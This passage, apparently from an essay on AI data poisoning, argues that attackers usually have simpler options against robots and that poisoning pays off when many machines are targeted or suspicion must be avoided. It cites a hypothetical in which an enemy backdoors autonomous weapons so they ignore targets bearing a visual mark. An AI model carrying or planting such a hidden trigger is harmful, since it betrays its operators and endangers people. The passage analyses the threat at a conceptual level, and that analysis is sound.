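Attackers often have easier options against robots, too. Anyone who can put a trigger object in front of a warehouse robot can usually put an obstacle in its path. Poisoning becomes more attractive when the attacker wants to affect many robots, avoid suspicion, or have someone else unknowingly supply the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case that meets the first two conditions, in which an enemy backdoors autonomous weapons so that they won't attack targets displaying a certain visual mark. The enemy could paint the mark on its own vehicles, and would have no simpler way to make every such weapon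 ignore them. Raff and colleagues would presumably take that case seriously too, since governments are among the exceptions to their advice.
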